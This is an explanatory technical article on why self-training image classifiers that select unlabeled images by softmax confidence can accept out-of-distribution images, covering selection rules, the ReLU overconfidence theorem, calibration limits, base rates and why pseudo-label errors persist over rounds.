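# Why self-training on confident pseudo-labels can take in out-of-distribution images and get worse over rounds

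## How self-training chooses unlabeled images

Self-training is a way to build an image classifier from fewer hand-labeled photographs. Developers train the classifier on the labeled images they have, use it to label a larger collection of unlabeled ones, and then train again on both. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labeled set with a large unlabeled one, and *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) counts it among the earliest such approaches. Developers use it mostly to save money, because unlabeled photographs are cheap to gather, while labeling takes human time and sometimes an expert's.

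A large pool of unlabeled images usually includes some that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as pictures of teapots in a pool for an animal classifier. These images are out-of-distribution (OOD), while images that belong to one of the classes are in-distribution (ID). Basic self-training has no separate step that removes OOD images. Only the rule that selects images for training can keep them out, and nearly all such rules rely on a single number, the classifier's confidence.

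### Confidence and pseudo-labels

For an image $x$, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat p(s\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_s(x)}{\exp f_1(x)+\dots+\exp f_K(x)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, so with $K$ known classes it is at least $1/K$. The known classes receive all of the probability, even when the image belongs to none of them.

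A pseudo-label is a label that a model, rather than a person, gives to an image. A hard pseudo-label is the single most probable class, and a soft one is the full set of class probabilities. If a classifier gives an image 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the hard label is "cat" and the soft label is all three numbers. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) traces the first use of pseudo-labels in deep learning for images to a 2013 paper by D.-H. Lee.

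Training on either kind of label normally minimizes the cross-entropy between the label $p$ and the prediction $\hat p$:

$$L(p,\hat p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log\hat p_i$$

With a hard label, only one term of the cross-entropy loss is nonzero, and training pushes the predicted probability of the assigned class toward one. A soft label also conveys the uncertainty of the model that produced it, because it includes that model's probabilities for the other classes.

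### The loop and its loss

Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, give a compact version of the procedure:

1. Train a model on the labeled images. This is the first teacher.
2. Let the teacher label every image in the pool.
3. Select a subset $I$ of the pool, for example by confidence.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the labeled images and on $I$ together.
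5. Make the student the teacher and go back to step 2.

One pass of labeling, selecting and retraining is a round. In round $t$, with $n$ labeled images $(x_i,y_i)$, the student $f^{(t+1)}$ minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,\hat p_{f^{(t+1)}}(x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{|I|}\sum_{z\in I}L\big(\hat p_{f^{(t)}}(z),\hat p_{f^{(t+1)}}(z)\big)$$

The first term compares the student with human labels, the second compares it with the teacher's soft labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Both terms are averages. If a tenth of the selected images are OOD, they make up a tenth of the examples in the second average, regardless of the size of the unlabeled pool.

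Versions of the loop differ in what they do with an image after selecting it. In the general algorithm that Amini and colleagues describe, selected images leave the pool and keep their labels, and the loop stops when the pool is empty or no more images are selected. In Augustin and Hein's version, each new teacher relabels the whole pool, so a later teacher could in principle drop an image that an earlier one selected.

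Self-training selects only some of the unlabeled images because, as Amini and colleagues note, if the teacher labeled the entire pool at once, the new classifier would perform just like the old one. The usual reason for selecting by confidence is the assumption that the classifier makes most of its mistakes close to the boundary between classes, so its labels for confident images are mostly right. That assumption is reasonable for a blurry cat that might be a dog, but it doesn't cover an image that belongs to neither class.

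### Selection rules

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. FixMatch, the method of Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, keeps an image only if its confidence reaches $\tau=0.95$. FixMatch computes the hard label from a lightly altered copy of the image (a flip or a small shift) and trains the model to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy. For a batch of $\mu B$ unlabeled images the loss is

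$$\ell_u=\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\mathbb 1\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\,H\big(\hat q_b,\;p(y\mid\mathcal A(u_b))\big)$$

where $q_b$ is the prediction on the light copy, $\hat q_b$ the hard label, $\mathcal A(u_b)$ the distorted copy and $H$ the cross-entropy. The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is one for images that pass and zero for the rest. Since the sum runs over passing images but the division is by the whole batch, the unlabeled data weigh little early in training, when few images pass, and more later.

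A higher $\tau$ gives better pseudo-labels but fewer of them. In a test with 250 labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Sohn and colleagues found the lowest error at 0.95, little harm from 0.97 or 0.99, and a loss of more than 1.5 points of accuracy at low thresholds. They concluded that quality matters more than quantity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MTSSL*, consider the exact value less important. They report accuracy curves that coincide even where thresholds differ a lot, and argue that correct and incorrect labels offset each other. The unlabeled images in the CIFAR-10 test come from the same ten classes as the labeled ones, so its errors are mix-ups among known classes.

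A fixed threshold also does not determine what share of the unlabeled images is accepted. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a threshold of 0.95 accepted about 35% of them when the first model was trained on 100 labeled images, and about 44% when it was trained on 299.

Another approach ranks the images and takes the most confident $k$ in each class. Noisy Student, the method of Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, combines this with a low threshold. Its target is ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Xie and colleagues first drop images with confidence of 0.3 or less, on the grounds that these are usually out-of-domain, then keep at most 130,000 images per class. Where a class has fewer than that, they duplicate images at random until the quota is full. So in a popular class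 the ranking does the filtering, while in a rare class everything above 0.3 gets in, and some of it counts more than once. (The name of a method does not settle its selection rule, incidentally. The reimplementation by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, has no confidence threshold at all.)

Some ranking schemes accept a larger proportion of the pool each round until every image has a label. Kage and colleagues describe one such method, by Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues. By the last round, these schemes have accepted every OOD image in the pool.

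A confidence threshold can be set by choosing a target precision, the share of selected images that belong to their assigned class, and using held-out data to find the threshold that achieves it. For each class, Augustin and Hein take the lowest threshold at which precision on held-out labeled images reaches the target, which is 99.8% for CIFAR-10. Those images all belong to known classes, so they can't show how often the classifier is confident about images from outside those classes. Augustin and Hein therefore compute a second threshold, which only 0.2% of held-out images of no known class exceed, and use the stricter of the two. Their unlabeled pool has about 80 million images. If nearly all of them are unrelated to the known classes, 0.2% is still about 160,000 images per class, which helps explain why they also cap the number selected, at five times the number of labeled images per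 class in the first round.

Meeting a precision target takes a lot of labeled data. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) shows that holding the excess labeling error to order $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ validation examples in each round. For an excess error of one percent, that is roughly ten thousand examples, up to a constant factor.

Adaptive rules move the threshold during training. FlexMatch, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gives each class its own. Let $\sigma_t(c)$ be the number of unlabeled images that the model has assigned to class $c$ with confidence above $\tau=0.95$, and $N$ the size of the pool. In its simplest form the threshold for class $c$ is

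$$\mathcal T_t(c)=\tau\cdot\frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max\{\max_{c'}\sigma_t(c'),\;N-\sum_{c'}\sigma_t(c')\}}$$

A class with few confident images gets a lower threshold, so more of its images enter training. The term $N-\sum\sigma_t$ is the number of images that have not yet passed 0.95. It keeps all thresholds low during an initial warm-up.

OOD images can interfere with that warm-up. Suppose half of a pool of 50,000 images is OOD and the other half is divided evenly among ten classes. If all of the ID images and none of the OOD images have passed 0.95, every class has $\sigma=2{,}500$, the denominator is 25,000, and every threshold is 0.095. Confidence with ten classes is always at least 0.1, so the whole pool passes, including the OOD images. This is a calculation for an artificial case, but in the one relevant benchmark result, FlexMatch had a lower error than FixMatch even though the pool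 contained OOD images. On STL-10 with 250 labels, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 8.2% for FlexMatch and 9.8% for FixMatch. These error rates do not measure how many OOD images either method accepted.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, drop the fixed 0.95 as well. Their overall threshold starts at $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and then follows a running average of the model's confidence on unlabeled images:

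$$\tau_t=\lambda\,\tau_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,m_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the mean confidence over the current batch of unlabeled images, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the average moves. FreeMatch then scales $\tau_t$ down for classes to which the model gives less probability on average. The threshold is meant to admit many images early and become stricter as the model's confidence grows. OOD images also enter the average, so they lower the threshold whenever the model is less confident on them than on the other images.

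### Separate rounds and continuous relabeling

In FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, the model being trained produces new pseudo-labels at every step, so there are no separate rounds. Sagawa and colleagues contrast FixMatch, which relabels with each batch, with Noisy Student, which fixes its pseudo-labels, trains a student to convergence and only then makes new ones. In a FixMatch run of about a million steps, an image near the confidence threshold can enter and leave the training set many times, whereas Noisy Student keeps the same images and labels for an entire training run.

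Papers define "self-training" differently. Sohn and colleagues use it as a synonym for "pseudo-labeling", while *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes the two only by how they decide which labels to keep. Augustin and Hein reserve "self-training" for methods with a separate teacher, and this narrower definition is the useful one for studying what happens over rounds.

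Evidence about fixed pseudo-labels is only indirect evidence about continuously updated ones, and vice versa. Direct comparisons disagree about which works better. *Online pseudo labeling for polyp segmentation with momentum networks* (2022) found that, for outlining growths in medical images, continuous updating gave better results than labels fixed in advance. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found fixed labels more stable, though for language models solving mathematics problems. Neither comparison was about out-of-distribution images.

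### What the pool contains

Most semi-supervised methods assume that every unlabeled image belongs to one of the known classes, which Augustin and Hein call the closed-world assumption. It holds in many benchmarks because researchers make them by taking a labeled dataset and hiding most of the labels. It fails for images from the web, because nobody has checked what they show. Augustin and Hein estimate that their pool of 80 million images includes about 100 unrelated images for each one that belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, which is a contamination ratio (the share of the pool that is OOD) of about 99%. Research on such pools is now called open-set semi-supervised learning, and *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) lists several recent methods for it.

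Definitions of OOD vary somewhat. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) would count a dog as OOD if its breed is missing from the training set. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) uses only the class, so the same dog is ID if "dog" is a known class. The class-based definition suits self-training better because "dog" is a correct pseudo-label for that image, while an image of a teapot has no correct pseudo-label if "teapot" is not a known class.

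OOD images also differ in how far they are from the known classes. Near-OOD images resemble those classes, as a wolf resembles a dog (*Vision Also You Need*, 2026), while far-OOD images plainly do not. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD datasets contain new classes in a similar kind of picture, and far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in style, as handwritten digits do from photographs. Both kinds can be selected for training, but near-OOD images are probably harder to keep out. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) observes that classifiers often assign them confidently to a plausible known class.

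### A teapot among the animals

This example uses a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and horse) and a pool of four images. The scores are invented, and softmax converts them to probabilities.

| Image | Scores (cat, dog, horse) | Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Pseudo-label | Passes 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.5, 6, 1 | 0.004, 0.989, 0.007 | dog | yes |
| Cat half under a blanket | 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | cat | no |
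| Horse in a field | 0, 1, 6 | 0.002, 0.007, 0.991 | horse | yes |
| Teapot | 4, 0, 0.5 | 0.954, 0.017, 0.029 | cat | yes |

The acceptance rate, the share of a group of images that passes the threshold, is two in three for the ID images and one in one for the OOD images. Selection precision is also two in three. Taking only the most confident image in each class would still select the teapot, because its confidence is higher than the real cat's.

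The student now trains on the original labeled images plus a dog, a horse and a teapot, and the teapot is its only new image labeled "cat". With a hard label, the loss on that image falls as the student's probability of "cat" rises from 0.954 toward 1.

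## Theory: why a classifier is confident about images of no known class

The teapot passed the threshold because its score for "cat" was 3.5 higher than its next-highest score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Scores of 4, 0 and 0.5 give the same confidence as scores of −6, −10 and −9.5. A classifier can therefore be confident about an image that matches all of its classes badly, as long as one class scores clearly higher than the others.

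### No option for "none of these"

The probability that an image shows a cat has two factors:

$$P(\text{cat}\mid x)=P(\text{cat}\mid x,\ \text{known})\cdot P(\text{known}\mid x)$$

An image is "known" if it belongs to one of the classifier's classes. Softmax estimates only the first factor, the probability of a class given that the image is known. *CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025), a paper on semi-supervised learning with unknown classes in the pool, defines softmax output the same way. For a teapot, the second factor, the probability that the image is known, is close to zero, and so is the product. The first factor can still be 0.954 if "cat" fits the teapot better than the other two classes do, even though none of the three fits well.

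*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general objection to using a classifier's uncertainty to find OOD images. Low confidence means that the choice among the known classes is unclear, but it doesn't show whether the image belongs to any of them. In the paper's example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane with a feature that separates cats from dogs, even though the airplane looks like neither.

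The mismatch also affects ID images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers are unsure about them because more than one label is right. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from outside the ImageNet classes and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image gets higher confidence than a random OOD image, so 0.5 is chance. The methods they tested did about as well as chance on a set of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. In self-training, these errors exclude useful images and admit unrelated ones.

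Fixing this by adding a class for "anything else" requires examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

A classifier can be highly confident on an OOD image because it has no option for "none of the known classes". In one large family of networks, this confidence must occur on some OOD inputs. These networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input far enough makes such a network nearly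 certain of its prediction.

The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or a close variant, ordinary pooling and a linear last layer. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within region $l$ its scores are linear functions plus a constant:

$$f(x)=V^l x+a^l$$

The only other condition is that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. If one did, the scores of two classes would change identically with every change in the input. Hein and colleagues think identical rows hardly ever occur in a normally trained network. Under these conditions, for almost every input $x$, the confidence on $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as the factor $\alpha>0$ grows.

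The proof follows the input along a straight line as $\alpha$ increases. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the line stays in one region forever. There the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$$

where $v_k$ is row $k$ of that region's matrix. The class with the largest slope $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ eventually overtakes the rest, whatever the constants are, and its lead then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Since softmax depends only on gaps, the confidence goes to 1. The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope.

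For example, suppose a classifier has two classes, and along some line its score for "cat" is $1.5\alpha$ and its score for "dog" is $\alpha+1$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Cat score | Dog score | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | dog | 0.622 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | tie | 0.500 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | cat | 0.731 |
| 8 | 12 | 9 | cat | 0.953 |
| 16 | 24 | 17 | cat | 0.999 |

At $\alpha=8$ the input passes a threshold of 0.95, although scaling it has added no evidence that it shows a cat. Dividing all scores by a constant would only increase the $\alpha$ needed to pass the threshold. The choice of network matters, though, because Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give every class a probability of about $1/K$ far from the data.

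Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can't be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They measured how much they had to scale random noise to get 99.9% confidence, and the median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, more than 98% of the resulting images still got confidence above 95% on all four datasets they tried. Valid images that belong to no known class but get high confidence are therefore easy to construct, but these are high-contrast noise, and an unlabeled pool of photographs will contain very little of that.

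### Ordinary photographs

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues that the usual account, in which confidence rises with distance from the training data, is misleading for images, because a photograph of a teapot has the same pixel range as a photograph of a cat and isn't a scaled-up version of any training image. If the usual account were complete, confidence would be useless for finding OOD images, but it reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% in the published results the paper collects.

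Their explanation starts from the last layer. If $z$ is the list of features that the network computes from an image, and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$, the score (leaving out a constant) is

$$f_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two. Confidence is high when the features are strong and point towards one class. Training tunes the network to respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unrelated image usually has few of these, or has them in odd combinations, so its features tend to be weaker and less well aligned with any class, and its confidence tends to be lower. As a check, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and ran about 100 million random patterns through it. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had traces of digits.

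This gives classifiers some protection against OOD images, but only against those without familiar features. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses a hypothesis by Dietterich and Guyer to describe such scores as measuring the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A teapot with a catlike outline would count as familiar, and its spout would do little to change that.

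Training may also remove the information that would show that the teapot belongs to no known class. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose that small weights learned in training shrink some features, which helps to separate the known classes but discards information that could tell known from unknown. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the loss can be nearly complete. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then gave it dogs. The three-class task doesn't require a network to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distance in those features got an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Confidence is computed from the same features, so it can't separate images whose features coincide either.

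Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributes. They trained a ResNet-18 network on each of five datasets and used images from the other four as OOD images. A softmax-based score reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on how densely the training images fill the feature space reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, partly because it extrapolates and partly because some ID images are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to OOD images whose features coincide with those of known classes. For CIFAR-10, the two figures were 3.6 and 10.7 points. The estimate assumes that their density model was good, since any weakness in it would inflate the share attributed to shared features. Even so, it suggests that shared features are the larger problem, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

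### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 95% of its labels are correct among images with a confidence of 0.95. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and that calibration can get worse even as classification errors become rarer. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the most widely deployed method for adjusting a network after training. It divides every score by one number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit a held-out set of labeled images. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it.

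Calibration is measured on a particular set of images, and the held-out images all belong to known classes. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) states that confidence calibrated on validation data should stay reliable on new in-distribution data. This guarantee can't extend to OOD images, because every pseudo-label on an OOD image is wrong and accuracy is therefore zero at every level of confidence. To be calibrated on OOD images, a classifier would need a confidence of zero, which softmax can't produce.

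A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on ID images and still produce very bad pseudo-labels, and the held-out data would not reveal the problem. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a confidence of 0.95 to a group of images from the pool, and half of them are OOD. Then 95% of the ID half have correct labels and none of the OOD half do, so only 47.5% of the group's pseudo-labels are correct.

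With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how images rank by confidence, because it divides every image's logit gap by the same number. With more classes the ranking can change, but $T$ is chosen without any information about OOD images, so it isn't chosen to rank them lower.

Milder changes in the data can also make a classifier's confidence unreliable. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) observes that researchers long tested new calibration methods mostly on data from the same distribution as the data used to calibrate. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019) tested methods on shifted data at a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that calibration after training fell short.

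*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on chest X-rays from one dataset and applied it to another. Confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four settings tested, because the fitted $T$ was below 1 and pushed every prediction towards certainty. Both datasets covered the same diseases, so this is only an analogy for images of unknown classes, where the held-out data are an even poorer guide.

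Overconfidence still adds to the problem. Bae and colleagues argue that it lets images of unseen classes through the filter, and their remedy includes recalibration. Lowering inflated confidence reduces the number of OOD images above a fixed threshold, but it also reduces the number of ID images there, and the quality of the selection depends on the ratio of the two.

### The base rate

Let $s$ be the ID share of the unlabeled pool, $a$ the acceptance rate of ID images and $b$ the acceptance rate of OOD images. The ID share of the selected set is then

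$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

Suppose 1% of a pool of one million images are ID, and a filter accepts 90% of the ID images and 1% of the OOD images. It selects 9,000 ID images and 9,900 OOD images, so only about 48% of the selection is ID even though the filter rejects 99% of OOD images. If 30% of the pool is ID, the same filter selects 270,000 ID images and 7,000 OOD images, and the ID share is about 97%. Selection precision is lower than the ID share in both cases, since some of the selected ID images will have the wrong label.

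Researchers in other fields know this as the base-rate fallacy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns of it in intrusion detection, where attacks are so rare that false alarms can outnumber true ones even when the false-alarm rate is small. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated pictures. If 1% of the pictures are synthetic, 57% of one detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% for a second detector whose false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. The base rate is also why Augustin and Hein still found many unrelated images with high confidence in their pool, even after training their teacher to give such images low confidence.

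Written as odds, the formula shows what a stricter threshold can achieve:

$$\frac{\text{ID selected}}{\text{OOD selected}}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

The first factor depends only on the pool, so changing the threshold affects only the ratio $a/b$. Raising the threshold can't increase $a$ or $b$, so it improves the selection only if $b$ falls by a larger proportion than $a$. The rates below are invented, for the pool of one million images with 1% ID.

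| Threshold | $a$ | $b$ | ID selected | OOD selected | ID share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Higher, OOD images drop out faster | 60% | 0.2% | 6,000 | 1,980 | 75% |
| Higher, both halve | 45% | 0.5% | 4,500 | 4,950 | 48% |
| Higher, ID images drop out faster | 30% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 4,950 | 38% |

In the third row, the developer loses half of the useful images without raising the ID share. The last row requires OOD images to be overrepresented at the very top of the confidence range, which can happen. Pearce and colleagues describe regions of the feature space where confidence is higher than on the training data, and Li and colleagues found classes outside ImageNet whose images lie far from any boundary between known classes. More often, a higher threshold probably helps somewhat. But to reach an ID share of 90% in this pool, with $a$ still at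 90%, $b$ would have to fall to about 0.1%.

### Measured acceptance rates

Hein and colleagues report a figure that can be used directly in the formula. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID test images pass, then count how many OOD images also pass. The results for their normally trained networks vary widely. The table includes SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 different classes.

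| Trained on | OOD images | Mean confidence on OOD images | OOD acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gray CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.49 | 0.3% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 0.82 | 37.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.80 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 85.6% |

High confidence is reasonable for some of the letters, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the images selected from an evenly mixed pool would be 57% ID, barely above the 50% expected from random selection. If only 1% of the pool were ID, the selected images would be 1.3% ID. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would probably be stricter than the one used for these numbers and reject more of both the ID and the OOD images.

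These networks date from 2018, but newer and larger ones still have the problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, including recent designs, with several ways of turning scores into a measure of uncertainty. With the threshold again set to pass 95% of ID images, more than 60% of OOD images passed on average. The problem also occurs in object detection, where a model finds and names each object in a picture. In *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, Liu, Ma and colleagues saw detectors confidently assign unknown objects to known classes, and these predictions then passed the threshold and became pseudo-labels.

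### Near and far images

If scaling and distance were the main cause of misplaced confidence, the most alien images ought to be the worst offenders. A recent measurement found the reverse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, trained a model on 200 labeled images from CIFAR-100, two per class, and computed the entropy of its predictions on three kinds of unlabeled images. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

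$$h(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all of the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally probable. ID images clustered at low entropy. The far-OOD images, house numbers from SVHN, clustered at high entropy, so most of them would fail a confidence threshold. The near-OOD images, photographs of other objects from Tiny ImageNet, were spread almost evenly across the range.

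This pattern makes the ReLU theorem less relevant in practice, but the pattern isn't universal. In the results of Hein and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted more house numbers than CIFAR-100 photographs. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) repeats the comparison with networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. Confidence separated house numbers from ID images with an AUROC of 88.2%, only about two points better than for CIFAR-100. The house-number result also varied much more with the random starting point of training, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 for CIFAR-100. In individual runs, networks gave highly confident labels to digits that look nothing like any CIFAR-10 class. A developer who trains a single teacher can't tell from the ID images whether it will do this.

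The pattern is even less clear when images are corrupted. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) examined models that keep adapting to corrupted images while in use. For most of the methods it compared, OOD images did not clearly outnumber ID images even at high entropy.

Pre-training may account for part of the disagreement. With 200 labels, the supervised baseline of Chen and colleagues classified 65% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, which would be very hard without pre-training. Pearce and colleagues found that ID and OOD features overlapped far less in networks pre-trained on ImageNet than in networks trained from scratch. Detecting OOD images by confidence alone gave an average AUROC of 99.0% with the pre-trained networks, against 87.7% with the others. However, the two groups used different datasets, and the pre-trained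 networks in the second study only had to separate very different kinds of images, such as satellite images, pets and bean leaves.

Near-OOD images remain a problem even in the more favorable measurement. Chen and colleagues plot entropy curves without giving acceptance rates, but we can estimate a rough rate from the shape of the curves. With 100 classes, entropy runs from 0 to about 4.6. Every prediction with entropy below 0.20 has a confidence above 0.95, and no prediction with entropy above 0.43 does. If near-OOD images were spread evenly over the range, between 4% and 9% of them would pass a threshold of 0.95. In a pool with 1% ID images and 99% near-OOD images, ID images would then make up at most 19% of the selection, even if all of them passed.

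## Theory: why later rounds do not undo the mistakes

In the earlier example, a teapot entered the training set with the label "cat", and the next student learns to reproduce that label. When a teacher mistakes a real cat for a dog, the labeled images include other cats, which pull the student back towards the right answer. The labeled images include no teapots, so none of them contradicts the teapot's label.

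### The recursion

Augustin and Hein put this into an equation. They analyze an idealized form of self-training in which the student learns from the labeled images and from soft labels on the whole pool, with no threshold, unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Let $p_{in}(x)$ be the density of image $x$ in the labeled distribution (how common such images are there) and $p_{all}(x)$ its density in the pool. If one image has two targets, the cross-entropy is lowest when the student predicts their weighted average:

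$$\hat p_{t+1}(k\mid x)=(1-w)\,p_{in}(k\mid x)+w\,\hat p_t(k\mid x),\qquad w=\frac{p_{all}(x)}{p_{in}(x)+p_{all}(x)}$$

Here $p_{in}(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for an image from the labeled distribution that looks like $x$. Subtracting this probability from both sides shows that each round multiplies the teacher's error by $w$. The table starts from an error of 0.4.

| $w$ | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
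|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.324 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose that ID images make up a share $s$ of the pool, follow the same distribution as the labeled images, and do not resemble any of the OOD images. For these ID images, $p_{all}=s\,p_{in}$, so $w=s/(1+s)$. The value of $w$ is 0.5 in a pool with no OOD images and about 0.01 in a pool that is 1% ID. In this idealized setting, errors on ID images fade quickly even when most of the pool is OOD. For a teapot, $p_{in}$ is zero and $w$ is 1, so the first teacher's prediction for it never changes.

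*Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) models a student's overall error rate with an equation of the same form, using one weight for the whole dataset. A single weight can't describe a pool in which some errors disappear within two rounds and others persist indefinitely.

### Why the starting point matters

Augustin and Hein use the recursion to prove that repeated rounds converge to an ideal classifier, which gives the true class probabilities wherever labeled images occur and $1/K$ to every class elsewhere. The value $1/K$ comes from the first teacher, which learns to give uniform predictions on the pool, and with $w=1$ later rounds preserve it. The result therefore doesn't show that later rounds undo a teacher's mistakes.

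An ordinary first teacher has no such training. If it gives the teapot a probability of 0.954 for "cat", the same algebra keeps the prediction at 0.954 in every later round. Augustin and Hein don't apply their result to an ordinary teacher, so this is an extrapolation. It is a small one, because their proof uses the uniform start only at round zero. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove a closely related result in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. When a student trains only on its teacher's soft labels, the teacher already minimizes the loss, so the student may never change.

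With near-OOD images, by contrast, repeated rounds can slowly create a confident mistake that the first teacher didn't make, even for the ideal classifier. Suppose some wolves in the pool look just like a few of the labeled dogs, so that $w$ is 0.9 instead of 1. The recursion then converges to the true class probability among labeled images with that appearance, which is 1 for "dog". With ten classes and a uniform start, the confidence in "dog" is 0.19 for the first teacher, 0.27 for its student and 0.34 for the next student, and it passes 0.95 at the 27th student.

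Augustin and Hein call the limit "just an asymptotic result" and warn that real networks become overconfident far from the data. One of their experiments comes close to running the recursion. It starts from the uniform teacher and gives soft labels to the whole pool, although it also selects some images and gives them more weight. In theory, the classifier should stay uncertain about far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, its OOD-detection AUROC rose from 98.95% to 99.10% in the first round, then fell to 98.72% and 98.35% in the next two. On CIFAR-100, it started at 91.76%, peaked at 93.16%, and was 92.17% after three rounds. These changes are small, but the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that a good starting point doesn't fully protect a real network.

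### Hard labels

The recursion assumes soft labels. A hard label turns a confidence of 0.97 into a target of 1, and for an OOD image with $w=1$ the ideal student predicts exactly that target. This removes the teacher's remaining uncertainty in one round, and later rounds cannot restore it.

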